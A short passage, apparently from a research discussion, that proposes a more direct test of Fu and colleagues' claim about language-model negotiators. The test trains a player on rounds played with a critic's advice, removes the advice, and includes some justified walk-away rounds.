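A more direct test of Fu and colleagues' claim would be to train a player on the rounds it played with a critic's advice, remove the advice from its prompt, and have it bargain with new opponents. If its gain per round stayed high, training would have stored what the critic taught in the player's weights. Including some rounds in which the player rightly walked away would keep it from learning that every negotiation should end in a deal.
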